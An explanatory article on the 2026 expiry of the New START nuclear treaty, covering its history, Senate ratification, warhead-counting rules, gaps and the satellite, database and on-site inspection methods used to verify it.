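# The expiry of New START and the end of binding US–Russia nuclear limits

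## What New START was and where it came from

New START was the last treaty limiting the nuclear weapons that the United States and Russia can fire at each other's homeland. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed it in 2010, it took effect in 2011, and it expired on 5 February 2026. Under the treaty, each country could deploy at most 1,550 warheads on long-range missiles and bombers, and each had a legal right to inspect the other's forces and receive data about them. Both may now deploy as many warheads as they can build or take out of storage, and each knows less about what the other is doing. The Federation of American Scientists noted in *The Aftermath* that, for the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons. It warned of a competition in which both sides plan for the worst case.

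### The weapons, and why rivals might cap them

New START covered only strategic nuclear weapons, which long-range missiles and heavy bombers can deliver to the other side's homeland. It did not cover non-strategic (or tactical) weapons, which have shorter ranges and include nuclear artillery shells, landmines, short-range missiles and bombs for smaller aircraft. Critics objected to that choice from the start.

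A strategic warhead can reach its target in three ways. Intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) launch from underground silos or large trucks, and submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs) launch from submarines. Heavy bombers carry bombs or cruise missiles. These differences matter in a crisis because an enemy knows where a silo is but has trouble finding a submarine at sea. A bomber also takes hours to reach its target and its crew can turn back, whereas a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

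Each government wants, above all, a second-strike capability, meaning that enough of its nuclear force would survive a surprise attack to retaliate, which makes such an attack pointless. The United States relies mainly on submarines for this. Russia keeps few submarines at sea and relies more on its truck-mounted ICBMs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022). Specialists use the term "strategic stability" for a situation in which neither side can gain by striking first or by racing to build more weapons.

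Missiles that carry several warheads make stability harder to keep. If each side has 100 missiles in silos, with one warhead apiece, an attacker must fire all of its missiles to destroy the other side's, because each silo takes at least one warhead. If every missile carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all 100 enemy missiles, and the 1,000 warheads on them, with just ten of its own if every warhead hits. Firing first then brings a large advantage, so a side that fears an attack has a reason to launch at the first alarm.

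A cap on nuclear weapons mostly addresses the arms race. If two countries that can already retaliate each add 500 warheads, both spend a great deal and neither is safer. But neither will hold back alone, because it can't be sure the other is holding back too. An agreed limit that can be checked lets each side plan around the other's actual arsenal and worry less about what else it might have. This doesn't require good relations, and a Biden administration official argued in 2021 that New START "makes even more sense when the relationship with Russia is adversarial". The limit has to cover the weapons that matter, because a cap on one kind gives both sides a reason to build the kinds it leaves out.

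### From SALT to the Moscow Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first, crude limits in May 1972, in an Interim Agreement that restricted missile launchers but not bombers or warheads. It held the United States to 1,054 ICBM silos and 710 submarine missile tubes, and the Soviet Union to 1,618 and 950, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such treaties. Later agreements set equal limits for both sides.

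A companion agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited each side to 200 interceptors, later 100. The treaty limited defences because a side with good enough defences could stop whatever missiles the other side had left after a first strike. The other side would then want more missiles.

SALT II, which would have limited each side to 2,250 missiles and bombers, never took effect. Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Both governments promised to observe its terms anyway, but Ronald Reagan dropped the US promise in 1986. The Interim Agreement had expired in October 1977, and the next treaty to cap long-range offensive weapons took effect in December 1994. For those 17 years, restraint depended at most on political pledges, so the claim that New START's expiry ended binding limits for "the first time since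 1972" is not quite accurate.

That next treaty was START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, months before the Soviet Union collapsed. Each side then had more than 10,000 strategic warheads. START I limited each to 6,000 warheads, as counted under the treaty's rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. It also let each side inspect the other's bases to check compliance.

START II, signed in 1993, would have cut each side's deployed strategic warheads to between 3,000 and 3,500 and banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads. Both legislatures approved it, but it never took effect because Russia's parliament had made its consent conditional on the US Senate approving a 1997 protocol and some amendments to the ABM Treaty. The Senate never approved them, and the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in June 2002 ended any chance of START II taking effect. Negotiations on START III,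 which would have covered the destruction of the warheads themselves, were supposed to begin once START II was in force, so they never began.

George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin signed a much less detailed agreement in Moscow in May 2002. The Moscow Treaty (officially the Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty, or SORT) set a ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed warheads but did not limit missiles or bombers. It had no agreed definition of "deployed", so each government counted in its own way. The ceiling was to take effect and expire on the same day, 31 December 2012. The treaty also had no verification system of its own, so the two countries relied on inspections under START I, which was due to expire on 5 December 2009.

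### Negotiating New START

In London in April 2009, Obama and Medvedev issued a joint statement confining the talks to strategic offensive arms, which excluded missile defences, non-strategic weapons and warheads in storage. Nearly all earlier treaties between the two countries had also left out non-strategic weapons, and the excluded issues looked too complex to settle in the time available. In Moscow that July, the presidents agreed on a range of 1,500 to 1,675 warheads and a much wider range of 500 to 1,100 missiles and bombers. Delegations led by Rose Gottemoeller for the United States and Anatoly Antonov for Russia were still negotiating when START I expired. They finished in March 2010, and the presidents signed the treaty in Prague on 8 April.

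New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. The U.S. State Department's *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* (2010) described the American aim as more stability at significantly lower levels of weapons, and gave the warhead limit as 74% below START I's. That percentage overstates the reduction because the two treaties counted warheads by different rules. In the first data exchange, in 2011, the United States declared 1,800 deployed warheads, so it had to remove 250, about 14%, within seven years.

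### The Senate and the money

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, so Obama needed Republican votes. Much of the bargaining was over money for the arsenal. Congress had already required the administration by law to submit, with the treaty, a plan for renewing American warheads, the plants that make them, and the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. The plan came to $180 billion over ten years, including $80 billion for warheads and plants. Linton Brooks, who had run the warhead programme under George W. Bush, said he would have "killed" for the budget the administration proposed for its first year.

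Some senators doubted that the money was enough, or that it would keep coming, and budget cuts in 2011 did delay parts of the programme. The projected cost later grew, with the Congressional Budget Office putting it at around $350 billion over ten years and $1.2 trillion over thirty. Senator Bob Corker, one of the 13 Republicans who voted for the treaty, said in 2018 that modernisation and warhead reductions "go hand in hand". The treaty expressly allowed both countries to modernise, so the deal did not violate it, but political support for New START in Washington depended on a commitment to rebuild the forces the treaty capped.

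The full Senate took up the treaty in December 2010, after the midterm elections and before the new Congress arrived. Opponents proposed amendments to remove language on missile defence and add language on non-strategic weapons. Supporters said these would kill the treaty, because any change to the text needed Russia's agreement and could reopen negotiations. The Senate voted the amendments down and put its demands on modernisation and missile defence in its resolution of ratification, which did not need Russia's agreement. It approved the treaty on 22 December by 71 to 26. START I had passed by 93 to 6 and the Moscow Treaty, which had no verification provisions, by 95 to 0, so the earlier near-consensus had ended more than three years before Russia annexed Crimea.

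Russia's lower house approved the treaty by 350 to 96 on 25 January 2011, and the upper house approved it unanimously the next day. Russian legislators added their own declarations, including one that Russia could withdraw if American missile defences undermined its deterrent. The treaty entered into force on 5 February 2011, when Hillary Clinton and Sergei Lavrov exchanged the final documents.

### What the opponents said

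Missile defence worried many of the senators who opposed the treaty. Its preamble mentioned the link between offensive and defensive arms, and Russia had warned when it signed that it might withdraw if American missile defences grew. Supporters replied that the treaty placed no limit on existing or planned American defences. Critics answered that Washington might hold back anyway to keep Russia in the treaty. Precedent supported the administration. The Soviet Union had threatened to withdraw from START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty, but Russia stayed in START I when the United States did leave. The fear that Washington would hold back also proved groundless, as the Obama administration discussed missile defence with Russia for years without accepting a limit.

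Critics complained that New START's verification was weaker than START I's. American monitors would no longer be stationed outside the Votkinsk plant, where Russia assembles its mobile ICBMs, and the two sides would share flight data from only a handful of missile tests a year. Supporters pointed out that START I's system was no longer available. Inspectors had been out of Russia since December 2009, and rejecting the treaty would keep them out. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, told the Senate that Russia could not achieve "militarily significant cheating". His standard was whether the United States would notice a violation in time to respond, which is easier to meet than catching every violation. He envisaged responding by adding stored warheads to American missiles, so his assurance depended on a reserve that New START did not limit.

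Other critics thought the treaty was pointless because Russia would shrink its forces anyway as old missiles wore out. But Russia's warhead count rose above the treaty limit of 1,550 while it was deploying new multiple-warhead missiles faster than it retired old ones, then fell to 1,444 by the February 2018 deadline. That looks more like a deliberate effort to meet the limit than the effect of ageing missiles, though Russia might have scrapped the same missiles without a treaty.

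The critics' complaint about non-strategic weapons has held up best. Russia had more than 2,000 operational ones, while the United States had around 200 in Europe. Senator Richard Lugar, a Republican supporter of the treaty, answered that most of the Russian weapons had very short ranges, served air defence at home, faced China or were in storage. William Perry and James Schlesinger, both former defence secretaries, testified that these weapons belonged in the next treaty and that New START was a step towards it. Obama proposed further cuts in 2013, but Russia wanted any deal to include limits on missile defences and on other countries' arsenals, and no further treaty followed. When New START ended, Thomas DiNanno, the senior American arms control official, called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage", as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’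 Treaty*. The critics were right about the gap, but it's much less clear that voting down New START would have closed it, given that Russia was unwilling to negotiate over these weapons with the treaty in place.

### Timeline, 2010–2026

- 8 April 2010: Obama and Medvedev sign New START in Prague.
- 22 December 2010: The US Senate approves it.
- 5 February 2011: The treaty enters into force.
- 5 February 2018: The three ceilings take effect, and both countries report that they have met them.
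- 2 August 2019: The United States leaves the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km.
- March 2020: The two sides halt New START inspections because of the coronavirus pandemic.
- 3 February 2021: They extend the treaty by five years, the most its text allows.
- 21 February 2023: Putin suspends Russia's participation. Russia's defence ministry promises to keep to the ceilings and to go on giving notice of missile tests, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*.
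- 22 September 2025: Putin offers to observe the ceilings for a year after the treaty ends.
- 5 February 2026: New START expires. Washington has not formally answered the offer.
- 11 February 2026: Lavrov tells the Russian parliament that Russia will stay within the ceilings as long as the United States does.
- 5 August 2026: Six months on, the two countries are holding no talks on a replacement, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).
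- 28 September 2026: The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, says that talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.
- 19 November 2026: Xi Jinping, Putin and Donald Trump meet in Shenzhen. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announce no arms control negotiations, as Reuters noted in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

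## What the treaty limited and how it counted weapons

### Three ceilings

Article II of New START set three limits: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not.

A launcher is a silo, a truck or a single submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. The treaty counted it as deployed if it contained a missile, unless it was only for testing or training. An empty silo therefore counted towards the limit of 800 but not the limit of 700.

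Any one of these ceilings would have been easy to evade on its own. With only the warhead limit, a country could have deployed 1,550 large missiles with one warhead each and stored thousands more warheads to add later. The limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers reduced the number of missiles that could carry those extra warheads. With only that limit, a country could have deployed 7,000 warheads by putting ten on each of 700 missiles.

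The ceiling of 800 limited how many empty launchers each country could keep. New START did not limit spare missiles in storage, so without this ceiling either country could have kept hundreds of empty silos ready to receive them. A country with 700 deployed missiles and bombers could have at most 100 more launchers and bombers in reserve. The two sides also agreed to ban systems for the "rapid reload" of launchers, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

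The gap between 700 and 800 also left room for maintenance. The United States has 14 submarines with 20 missile tubes each, or 280 launchers, but two submarines are usually in overhaul with no missiles aboard. That leaves at most 240 launchers deployed, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains. In 2014 the Pentagon settled on a force of exactly 800, with 700 deployed: 454 silos (400 loaded), 280 submarine tubes (240 deployed) and 66 bombers (60 deployed).

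START I had set more detailed limits. Within its overall limit of 6,000 warheads, it allowed up to 4,900 on ballistic missiles, 1,540 on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ones. It also limited the total payload that each side's missiles could lift. The United States had wanted several of these limits because it considered heavy and mobile Soviet missiles especially dangerous. New START dropped all of these limits and let each country choose its own mix of weapons. The United States wanted that freedom for its own forces, and Russia objected to rules on mobile missiles that in practice applied only to Russia. American officials had also come to accept that mobile missiles, because they are hard to destroy, could make Russia's forces more secure and a crisis less dangerous. But nothing in New START discouraged silo-based missiles with many warheads, which create the strongest incentive to strike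 first.

### What counted as one warhead

Under START I, each side calculated the other's warhead total by counting its launchers and multiplying by an agreed number for each type of missile, usually the most warheads that anyone had tested on it. Under New START, they counted the re-entry vehicles actually on each missile. These are the cones that protect warheads from heat as they fall back through the atmosphere. A conventional warhead on one of these missiles would have counted the same as a nuclear one.

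The two methods could produce very different counts. In March 2021 the United States had 912 warheads on 206 deployed submarine missiles, or between four and five per missile. START I assigned eight warheads to each missile of this type, so under its rule the same missiles would have counted as 1,648 warheads. New START's method was more accurate, but it also let a country meet the warhead limit by removing warheads from its missiles while keeping the missiles. The United States made much of its reduction this way, according to the Congressional Research Service.

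Each country declared its own total, and inspectors checked a sample of missiles. That method could not work for bombers because neither country normally keeps nuclear weapons aboard them, so inspectors would have found none. The negotiators instead counted each nuclear-equipped bomber as one warhead, which the Congressional Research Service calls arbitrary. Each aircraft could actually carry between 6 and 20 weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2010).

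There was a strategic case for undercounting bombers' warheads, because bombers are poor weapons for a surprise attack and undercounting encourages both sides to rely on them more than on missiles. START I also undercounted them, but by less. It counted an American bomber that could carry 20 nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads.

New START counted each bomber as one warhead. The Congressional Research Service's estimates for 2010 gave Russia 856 weapons for 77 bombers and the United States 500 for 94. The treaty counted those 171 aircraft as 171 warheads, which left almost 1,200 weapons out of the count without either country moving or dismantling any. An early critique, the New Paradigms Forum's *The “New START” Agreement*, argued that the treaty might therefore not reduce deployed warheads at all.

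That was a fair objection to the advertised size of the cuts, but counting under the older Moscow Treaty was odd too. The United States counted the weapons stored at its bomber bases, and over several years it moved many of them to central storage, where they didn't count.

### The last exchange of totals

Russia and the United States exchanged totals for the last time in September 2022, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. The figures below, for 1 September, come from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), a website that tracks Russia's arsenal.

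| | Limit | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,550 | 1,549 | 1,420 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 540 | 659 |
| Launchers and bombers, deployed or not | 800 | 759 | 800 |

Six months later, after Russia had suspended its participation, the United States published figures of 1,419 warheads, 662 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. The column for Russia read "Not provided" (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023).

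Russia was one warhead short of the limit but had 160 fewer deployed missiles and bombers than the treaty allowed. The United States had used its whole allowance of launchers but was 130 warheads below the limit. Russia seems to have compensated for having fewer launchers by building missiles that can each carry more warheads. It kept many of those warheads in storage because of the treaty limit, as the Federation of American Scientists explained in *Amidst Nuclear Saber Rattling, New START Treaty Demonstrates Importance* (2022).

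Small changes in these totals are weak evidence of whether an arsenal is growing. The American count rose by 84 warheads and 20 deployed launchers between March and September 2020, probably because one submarine had returned from maintenance.

Independent estimates of deployed warheads were higher than the declared totals, mainly because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. *Russian nuclear weapons 2023* (2023), which included weapons at bomber bases, estimated that Russia had 1,674 strategic warheads deployed in early 2023, 125 more than it had declared in September 2022.

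Independent analysts have put the number of deployed American warheads at about 1,770, while Washington declared 1,420 under the treaty. The treaty's counting rules explain almost all of the difference. The analysts' total includes 400 warheads on ICBMs, about 970 on submarine missiles, 300 at bomber bases and 100 non-strategic bombs in Europe. The treaty counted the 1,370 missile warheads, but it counted each of the roughly 45 deployed bombers as one warhead and did not cover the bombs in Europe. This gives a total of about 1,415, within five of the declared figure.

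By another measure, the official totals were slightly too high. The Federation of American Scientists calculated that the two countries' combined count included about 100 warheads that were not on any missile or aircraft, because the bombers normally carry no nuclear weapons.

### Taking launchers off the count

A launcher or bomber counted toward the treaty's limits until its owner destroyed or converted it under rules in the treaty's Protocol, a longer document of definitions and procedures. These rules were much easier to meet than START I's. To remove a silo from the count under START I, a country had to blow it up or dig it out to a depth of several metres. Under New START, it could also fill the silo with gravel or devise its own method.

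The difference was greater for submarines. START I required a country to cut the whole missile section out of the hull. New START let it disable individual tubes by removing their hatches and the gas generators used in launching, while other tubes on the same submarine still carried nuclear missiles. A country could keep a bomber in service if it altered the plane so that it could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The country might have to demonstrate its method, but the other side had no right to reject it.

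Some of the American reductions involved weapons that had already left nuclear service. Under START I, 100 empty silos still counted, as did B-1 bombers that no longer had a nuclear role and four submarines that now carried conventional cruise missiles. New START let the United States remove these from the count at little cost. Other conversions affected forces still in nuclear use. The navy disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 nuclear-armed submarines, and the air force made some of its B-52 bombers conventional-only.

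Russia disputed the American count for the second group. When its foreign ministry released the September 2022 totals, it said the count left out 41 B-52H bombers, 56 submarine tubes and four silos. TASS's *Russia, US exchanged weapons counts under New START Treaty in September* (2022) reported that the ministry could not verify that the bombers and tubes were now unfit for nuclear use. The ministry also objected that Washington had relabelled the four silos as "training silos", a category it said was not in the treaty. Adding all 101 items back would have put the United States at 901, above the limit of 800.

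Washington had the better argument on procedure, because the Protocol entitled Russia to a demonstration of the conversions but not to a veto over them. Russia's worry still had some substance, because the United States could deploy 448 more warheads if it could restore the 56 tubes and put a missile with eight warheads in each. The treaty had a forum for raising such disputes, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, but nobody had the authority to settle them. Russia had been complaining since at least February 2018 and had said that Washington should resolve the matter before any extension. It then agreed to the 2021 extension anyway, with the matter unresolved, which suggests that it valued the limits on American forces more than it feared the conversions.

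### What the treaty left out

The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, so a country could comply by moving warheads from missiles to depots, and it could later put them back. In 2022 the Federation of American Scientists estimated that the United States had close to 2,000 strategic warheads in storage and Russia about half as many. Between February 2011 and March 2022 the two countries together reduced their deployed warheads by 348, about 4% of the 8,185 warheads in their military stockpiles. After the treaty expired, they could deploy hundreds more within weeks, according to Knox (2026) in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*.

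By early 2023, Russia had 1,816 non-strategic weapons that the treaty did not count, according to *Russian nuclear weapons 2023*. That was more than the treaty's limit on deployed strategic warheads.

The treaty placed only one limit on missile defence: Article V barred both sides from converting ICBM silos or submarine tubes to hold defensive interceptors, and from putting long-range missiles in launchers built for interceptors. Russia feared that the United States might fill silos with interceptors and later swap them for nuclear missiles. The United States had already converted five silos at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Russia agreed to leave those out of the count, and the United States agreed not to convert any more. The United States gave up little, since new interceptor silos would cost less than converted ones, according to testimony to Congress by the head of the Missile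 Defense Agency.

### New kinds of weapon

In March 2018 Putin announced several new nuclear weapons meant to get past American missile defences. New START applied only to ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers, so whether it covered each new weapon depended on how that weapon reached its target.

Two of the new weapons, Sarmat and Avangard, fitted the first category. Sarmat is a large ICBM with multiple warheads, and Avangard is a manoeuvring glider launched on an ICBM. The Federation of American Scientists considered both covered by the treaty, provided that the two governments formally brought them under it.

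The treaty's categories did not cover Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, or Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile that NATO calls Skyfall. Either might threaten American territory, but neither is a ballistic missile or a bomber. Putin also announced an air-launched hypersonic missile whose status under the treaty was doubtful.

Article V allowed a country that believed "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" was emerging to raise the question in the Bilateral Consultative Commission. The treaty did not specify what would happen if the two sides disagreed, or whether the weapon's owner had to wait for an answer before deploying it. Russia's 2011 ratification law stated that the two sides should agree how to count a new weapon before either deployed it. Russian legislators were thinking of American plans for fast, long-range conventional weapons. The United States replied that it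 could deploy such weapons before the discussions had finished. This position later made it harder for the United States to insist that Russia wait before deploying its own new weapons.

Critics found another possible gap in the definition of a mobile launcher, which referred to a "self-propelled" vehicle. A railway wagon is pulled by a locomotive, so Russia might have claimed that a missile launcher on one did not count. This worry was weaker because the Protocol also defined an ICBM launcher as any device for containing and launching an ICBM, which would include one on a train, and because Russia had closed its last base for rail-mobile missiles in 2007.

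In 2022 the Federation of American Scientists thought Poseidon and Burevestnik were unlikely to upset the balance, because Russia had deployed neither and seemed to be planning only small numbers. DiNanno (2026) said in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* that Russia had successfully tested both within the previous few months.

### Did the gaps make it a weak treaty?

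The day after New START expired, DiNanno argued that it had constrained only one side. He said it covered almost all deployed American nuclear forces but only a fraction of Russia's stockpile. This compares America's deployed weapons with Russia's entire stockpile. As a share of each country's whole stockpile, the treaty counted about 38% of American warheads in 2022 and about 35% of Russian ones. It also covered most of Russia's deployed weapons, since *Russian nuclear weapons 2023* lists all of Russia's non-strategic warheads as being in reserve.

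His claim about Russia's lead in non-strategic weapons was better supported. That lead matters most to the NATO members within range of those weapons, and New START offered them little direct protection.

Schneider (2026), in *No Extension of the New START Treaty*, called New START the worst arms control treaty since the Reagan administration. He complained that it had only three limits and did not restrict the quality of weapons, and that when it took effect only the United States had to reduce its deployed forces. Russia did begin below the warhead ceiling, with 1,537, but it later rose to 1,796 and had to remove at least 246 before the 2018 deadline. Russia stayed far below the ceiling of 700 missiles and bombers throughout, so that limit never forced it to make cuts.

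The best defence of the treaty is that it limited the weapons which mattered most in a sudden nuclear war and which each side could realistically check. Silos and submarines are large enough for satellites to watch, and inspectors can count the warheads on a missile without learning how they work. Stored warheads are much smaller and easier to hide. Limiting them would have required a level of access to storage sites that the Congressional Research Service doubted either government would accept.

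This defence works better for stored warheads than for the other gaps. A torpedo the size of Poseidon is not obviously harder to count than a submarine missile, and the two governments could have added it to the treaty if both had wanted to. Non-strategic weapons were hard to verify, and they were also hard to negotiate over because Russia had far more of them than the United States and relied on them to offset weaknesses in its conventional forces.

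## How each side checked the other

Each government declared its own numbers under New START, and the other had several ways to check them. Satellites could find most of the missiles and bombers. A shared database listed where each one should be and how many warheads each missile base held, and inspectors could arrive at short notice to compare the list with what was there.

### What satellites can and cannot show

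Satellites and other remote sensors, known in treaties as "national technical means", work best on large objects in known places, such as silos, submarines in port and bombers parked at airfields. Truck-mounted missiles are harder to follow because the trucks move around and spend much of their time in garages.

Satellite pictures do not show how many warheads a missile carries, because the warheads sit under a nose cone and the missile sits in a silo, a canister or a submarine. An American submarine missile with one warhead looks the same from orbit as one with eight. Analysts can estimate from past tests how many warheads a missile could carry, but New START counted the number actually on board.

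The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) indicates how much a government can learn without the other side's help. Russia had by then sent no treaty data for almost two years. The department had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits during 2024. It thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, but it could not be sure. The department said that inspections and data would have reduced this uncertainty but not eliminated it.

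Because verification depended so much on satellites, Article X of the treaty barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons in ways that prevented satellite monitoring. It allowed weather shelters and the usual cover at missile bases. Other rules made satellite monitoring easier. A country that took a missile truck out of service but kept the vehicle for another use had to repaint the surfaces visible from above in a different colour or pattern, according to the Congressional Research Service.

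Remote sensors can also pick up telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios back during a test flight. START I barred the two sides from encrypting it. Telemetry mattered more then, because test flights helped to show how many warheads each type of missile should be counted as carrying. Neither side needed telemetry to check New START's limits, but the treaty kept a smaller exchange, covering up to five launches a year, with each side giving as much as it received. In practice they exchanged data on one launch a year. Each side learned something about the other's missiles, but the data contributed little to verification.

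### A database with serial numbers

Twice a year, each country had 30 days to send the other updated figures. These showed how many warheads the sender had deployed in total, on ICBMs, on submarine missiles, and at each ICBM and submarine base. The base figures mattered most to inspectors because they could check those figures by looking at individual missiles.

Each missile and bomber also had a permanent serial number, which the treaty called a unique identifier. The owner marked it on the missile's first stage and copied it onto the canister. For a deployed missile, the number also had to appear on or near the launcher. Under START I, the two sides had recorded serial numbers only for mobile ICBMs, but New START extended this to all the missiles and bombers it covered. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* counted this among the new provisions that significantly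 improved American knowledge of Russia's arsenal.

Between the six-monthly updates, the two countries kept the database current by notifying each other of changes. When a missile or bomber moved from one declared site to another, or changed from deployed to non-deployed, its owner told the other side through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices the two governments use to exchange such messages. A country also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory.

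If Russia moved a missile with four warheads from its silo to a storage depot, it would notify the United States, which could infer that Russia's deployed total had probably fallen by four. The United States could look for the move by satellite. Months later, inspectors at the depot could read the missile's serial number and confirm that it was the one Russia had reported. The State Department said in a 2023 statement that most notifications existed to help each side verify the other's compliance, "especially in combination with on-site inspections".

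The serial numbers made it risky to mix undeclared missiles in with declared ones. If Russia had kept 30 extra mobile missiles at its ordinary bases and depots, inspectors would have exposed the violation by finding a single one with an unlisted number. Russia could instead have hidden them at an undeclared site, where New START gave inspectors no right to go, but it would then have had to build, move and maintain 30 large missiles without American intelligence noticing.

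Verification was probably weakest at the factory. The 48-hour notice replaced the American monitors stationed at Votkinsk under START I, and it helps only if the missiles' owner sends it. The change had limited practical effect while Russia was building few missiles, but it would have mattered more if production had risen sharply. One American inspector recalled that months could pass at Votkinsk without a missile to inspect.

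### A Type One inspection, step by step

The treaty allowed each country ten "Type One" inspections a year, at bases with deployed missiles or bombers. Only these inspections let one side count the other's warheads directly. The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* (2010) set detailed rules for them, including a requirement that inspectors wear civilian clothes.

An American team had to give Russia at least 32 hours' notice before landing at an agreed airport, but it did not have to say which base it would visit. Its aircraft used the call sign "START" with a number in the odd hundreds, and Russian flights to the United States used even hundreds. At the airport, Russian officials examined the team's equipment, which included tape measures, compasses, torches and tamper-proof seals, and could impound anything that seemed to have a purpose other than inspection. The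 Russians supplied the camera, and a Russian escort took any photographs.

The team leader named the base within four hours of landing, and restrictions took effect there within another hour. Nobody could then remove missiles or any container large enough to hold one, begin to add or remove warheads, open a closed silo, or send a submarine out of the base's waters. Russia therefore had well over a day's warning that an inspection was coming, but at most an hour to change anything at the chosen base.

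At the base, the Russians told the American inspectors how many warheads were on each deployed missile there. The inspectors chose a missile only after receiving these figures, so the Russians had to commit to a number for every missile before they knew which one the Americans would open.

If the missile was in a silo, the inspectors first checked the silo's coordinates with a satellite navigation receiver to confirm that they had been brought to the right one. They then watched the silo from within about 50 metres, and the escorts had to show that vehicles coming and going held no warheads. The Russians could remove the missile's front section and prepare it for inspection somewhere the inspectors couldn't see, such as a closed building. If they used a building, the inspectors searched it beforehand and watched or sealed the exits.

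The hosts could cover each re-entry vehicle, the cone that contains a warhead, so long as the inspectors could still tell how many there were. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look, from no more than five metres away. If the Russians had declared four warheads on that missile, the inspectors had to see four covered re-entry vehicles. Afterwards they could search the building again, and look under the nose cone, in case someone had removed a warhead and left it there.

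A missile's front end may also carry objects that are not warheads. The hosts had to convince the inspectors that any such object was not nuclear, and they could use a neutron detector to do so. Plutonium gives off neutrons, and the several kilograms in a typical warhead emit hundreds of thousands every second.

The escort measured the natural background at least 50 metres from the missile, then measured the object. The object passed if its count was no higher than B + 4√B, where B was the average background count. With a background of 100, the threshold was 140. A count of 100 typically varies by about 10, its square root, so a non-nuclear object would very rarely fail by chance. A plutonium warhead close to the detector would far exceed the threshold. Neither side used the detector to prove that an object was a nuclear warhead, since conventional warheads also counted toward the treaty's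 warhead limit.

At an air base, the team could choose up to three bombers instead of a missile and count any nuclear weapons aboard. At missile and submarine bases, it could also check spare missiles against the database.

### Type Two inspections and the totals

Each country could also carry out eight "Type Two" inspections a year at places without deployed weapons, such as storage depots, repair plants, test ranges and training sites. Inspectors checked the number and type of missiles and launchers, read serial numbers, and confirmed that the country had destroyed or converted the weapons it had taken off the count. They did not count warheads. They could also return to sites that a country had formally closed, to make sure it had stopped using them.

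The annual quota of 18 inspections was lower than START I's 28, but a Type One inspection combined two visits that START I had counted separately. The Congressional Research Service considered the two quotas essentially equivalent. The Heritage Foundation's *New START: Potemkin Village Verification* was much harsher. It listed 12 kinds of inspection and exhibition under START I and argued that only two of the old treaty's verification provisions had survived relatively intact.

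New START dropped some useful rights, including START I's inspections of suspect sites. But its inspectors could check the actual number of warheads on a particular missile, while START I's could confirm only that a missile had no more than the number assigned to its type. This made New START's inspections a better test of the limit that most worried both sides. Amy Woolf suggested in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* that after the Cold War each country might be more confident that the other intended to comply. That was a reasonable argument for a cheaper system in 2010, but it became much weaker after 2014.

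In the treaty's first seven years, both countries carried out every inspection it allowed, even after relations collapsed over Crimea in 2014. The State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update* recorded that each side conducted all 18 of its permitted inspections in 2011. According to the Arms Control Association, the combined total had reached 252 by February 2018, which is the maximum of 36 a year for seven years.

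By spring 2020 the State Department had counted 328 inspections and 19,852 notifications, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Decade After Signing, New START Treaty Is Working*. Nine full years at the maximum rate would give 324 inspections, so the two countries had apparently carried out four more before the pandemic stopped inspections. The notifications averaged about six a day.

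### What ten spot checks can catch

A simplified calculation shows that inspecting ten missiles a year can make large-scale cheating risky, even though ten is a small sample of a force of several hundred.

Suppose that a country secretly puts extra warheads on a share *f* of its missiles, and that inspectors check *k* missiles at random. Each check misses the overloaded missiles with probability 1 − *f*, so all *k* checks miss them with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

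1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*.

The table applies this to an imaginary force of 500 missiles, close to the size of Russia's, with two extra warheads on each overloaded missile.

| Overloaded missiles | Extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year (10 checks) | In two years (20 checks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | 10 | 10% | 18% |
| 40 (8%) | 80 | 57% | 81% |
| 125 (25%) | 250 | 94% | over 99% |

A country that overloaded 8% of its missiles would gain 80 warheads, about 5% of the treaty limit, and would more likely than not be caught within a year. It would probably escape notice for years if it overloaded only five missiles, but the ten extra warheads would make no difference in a war. These results fit Robert Gates's standard of noticing a significant violation in time to respond.

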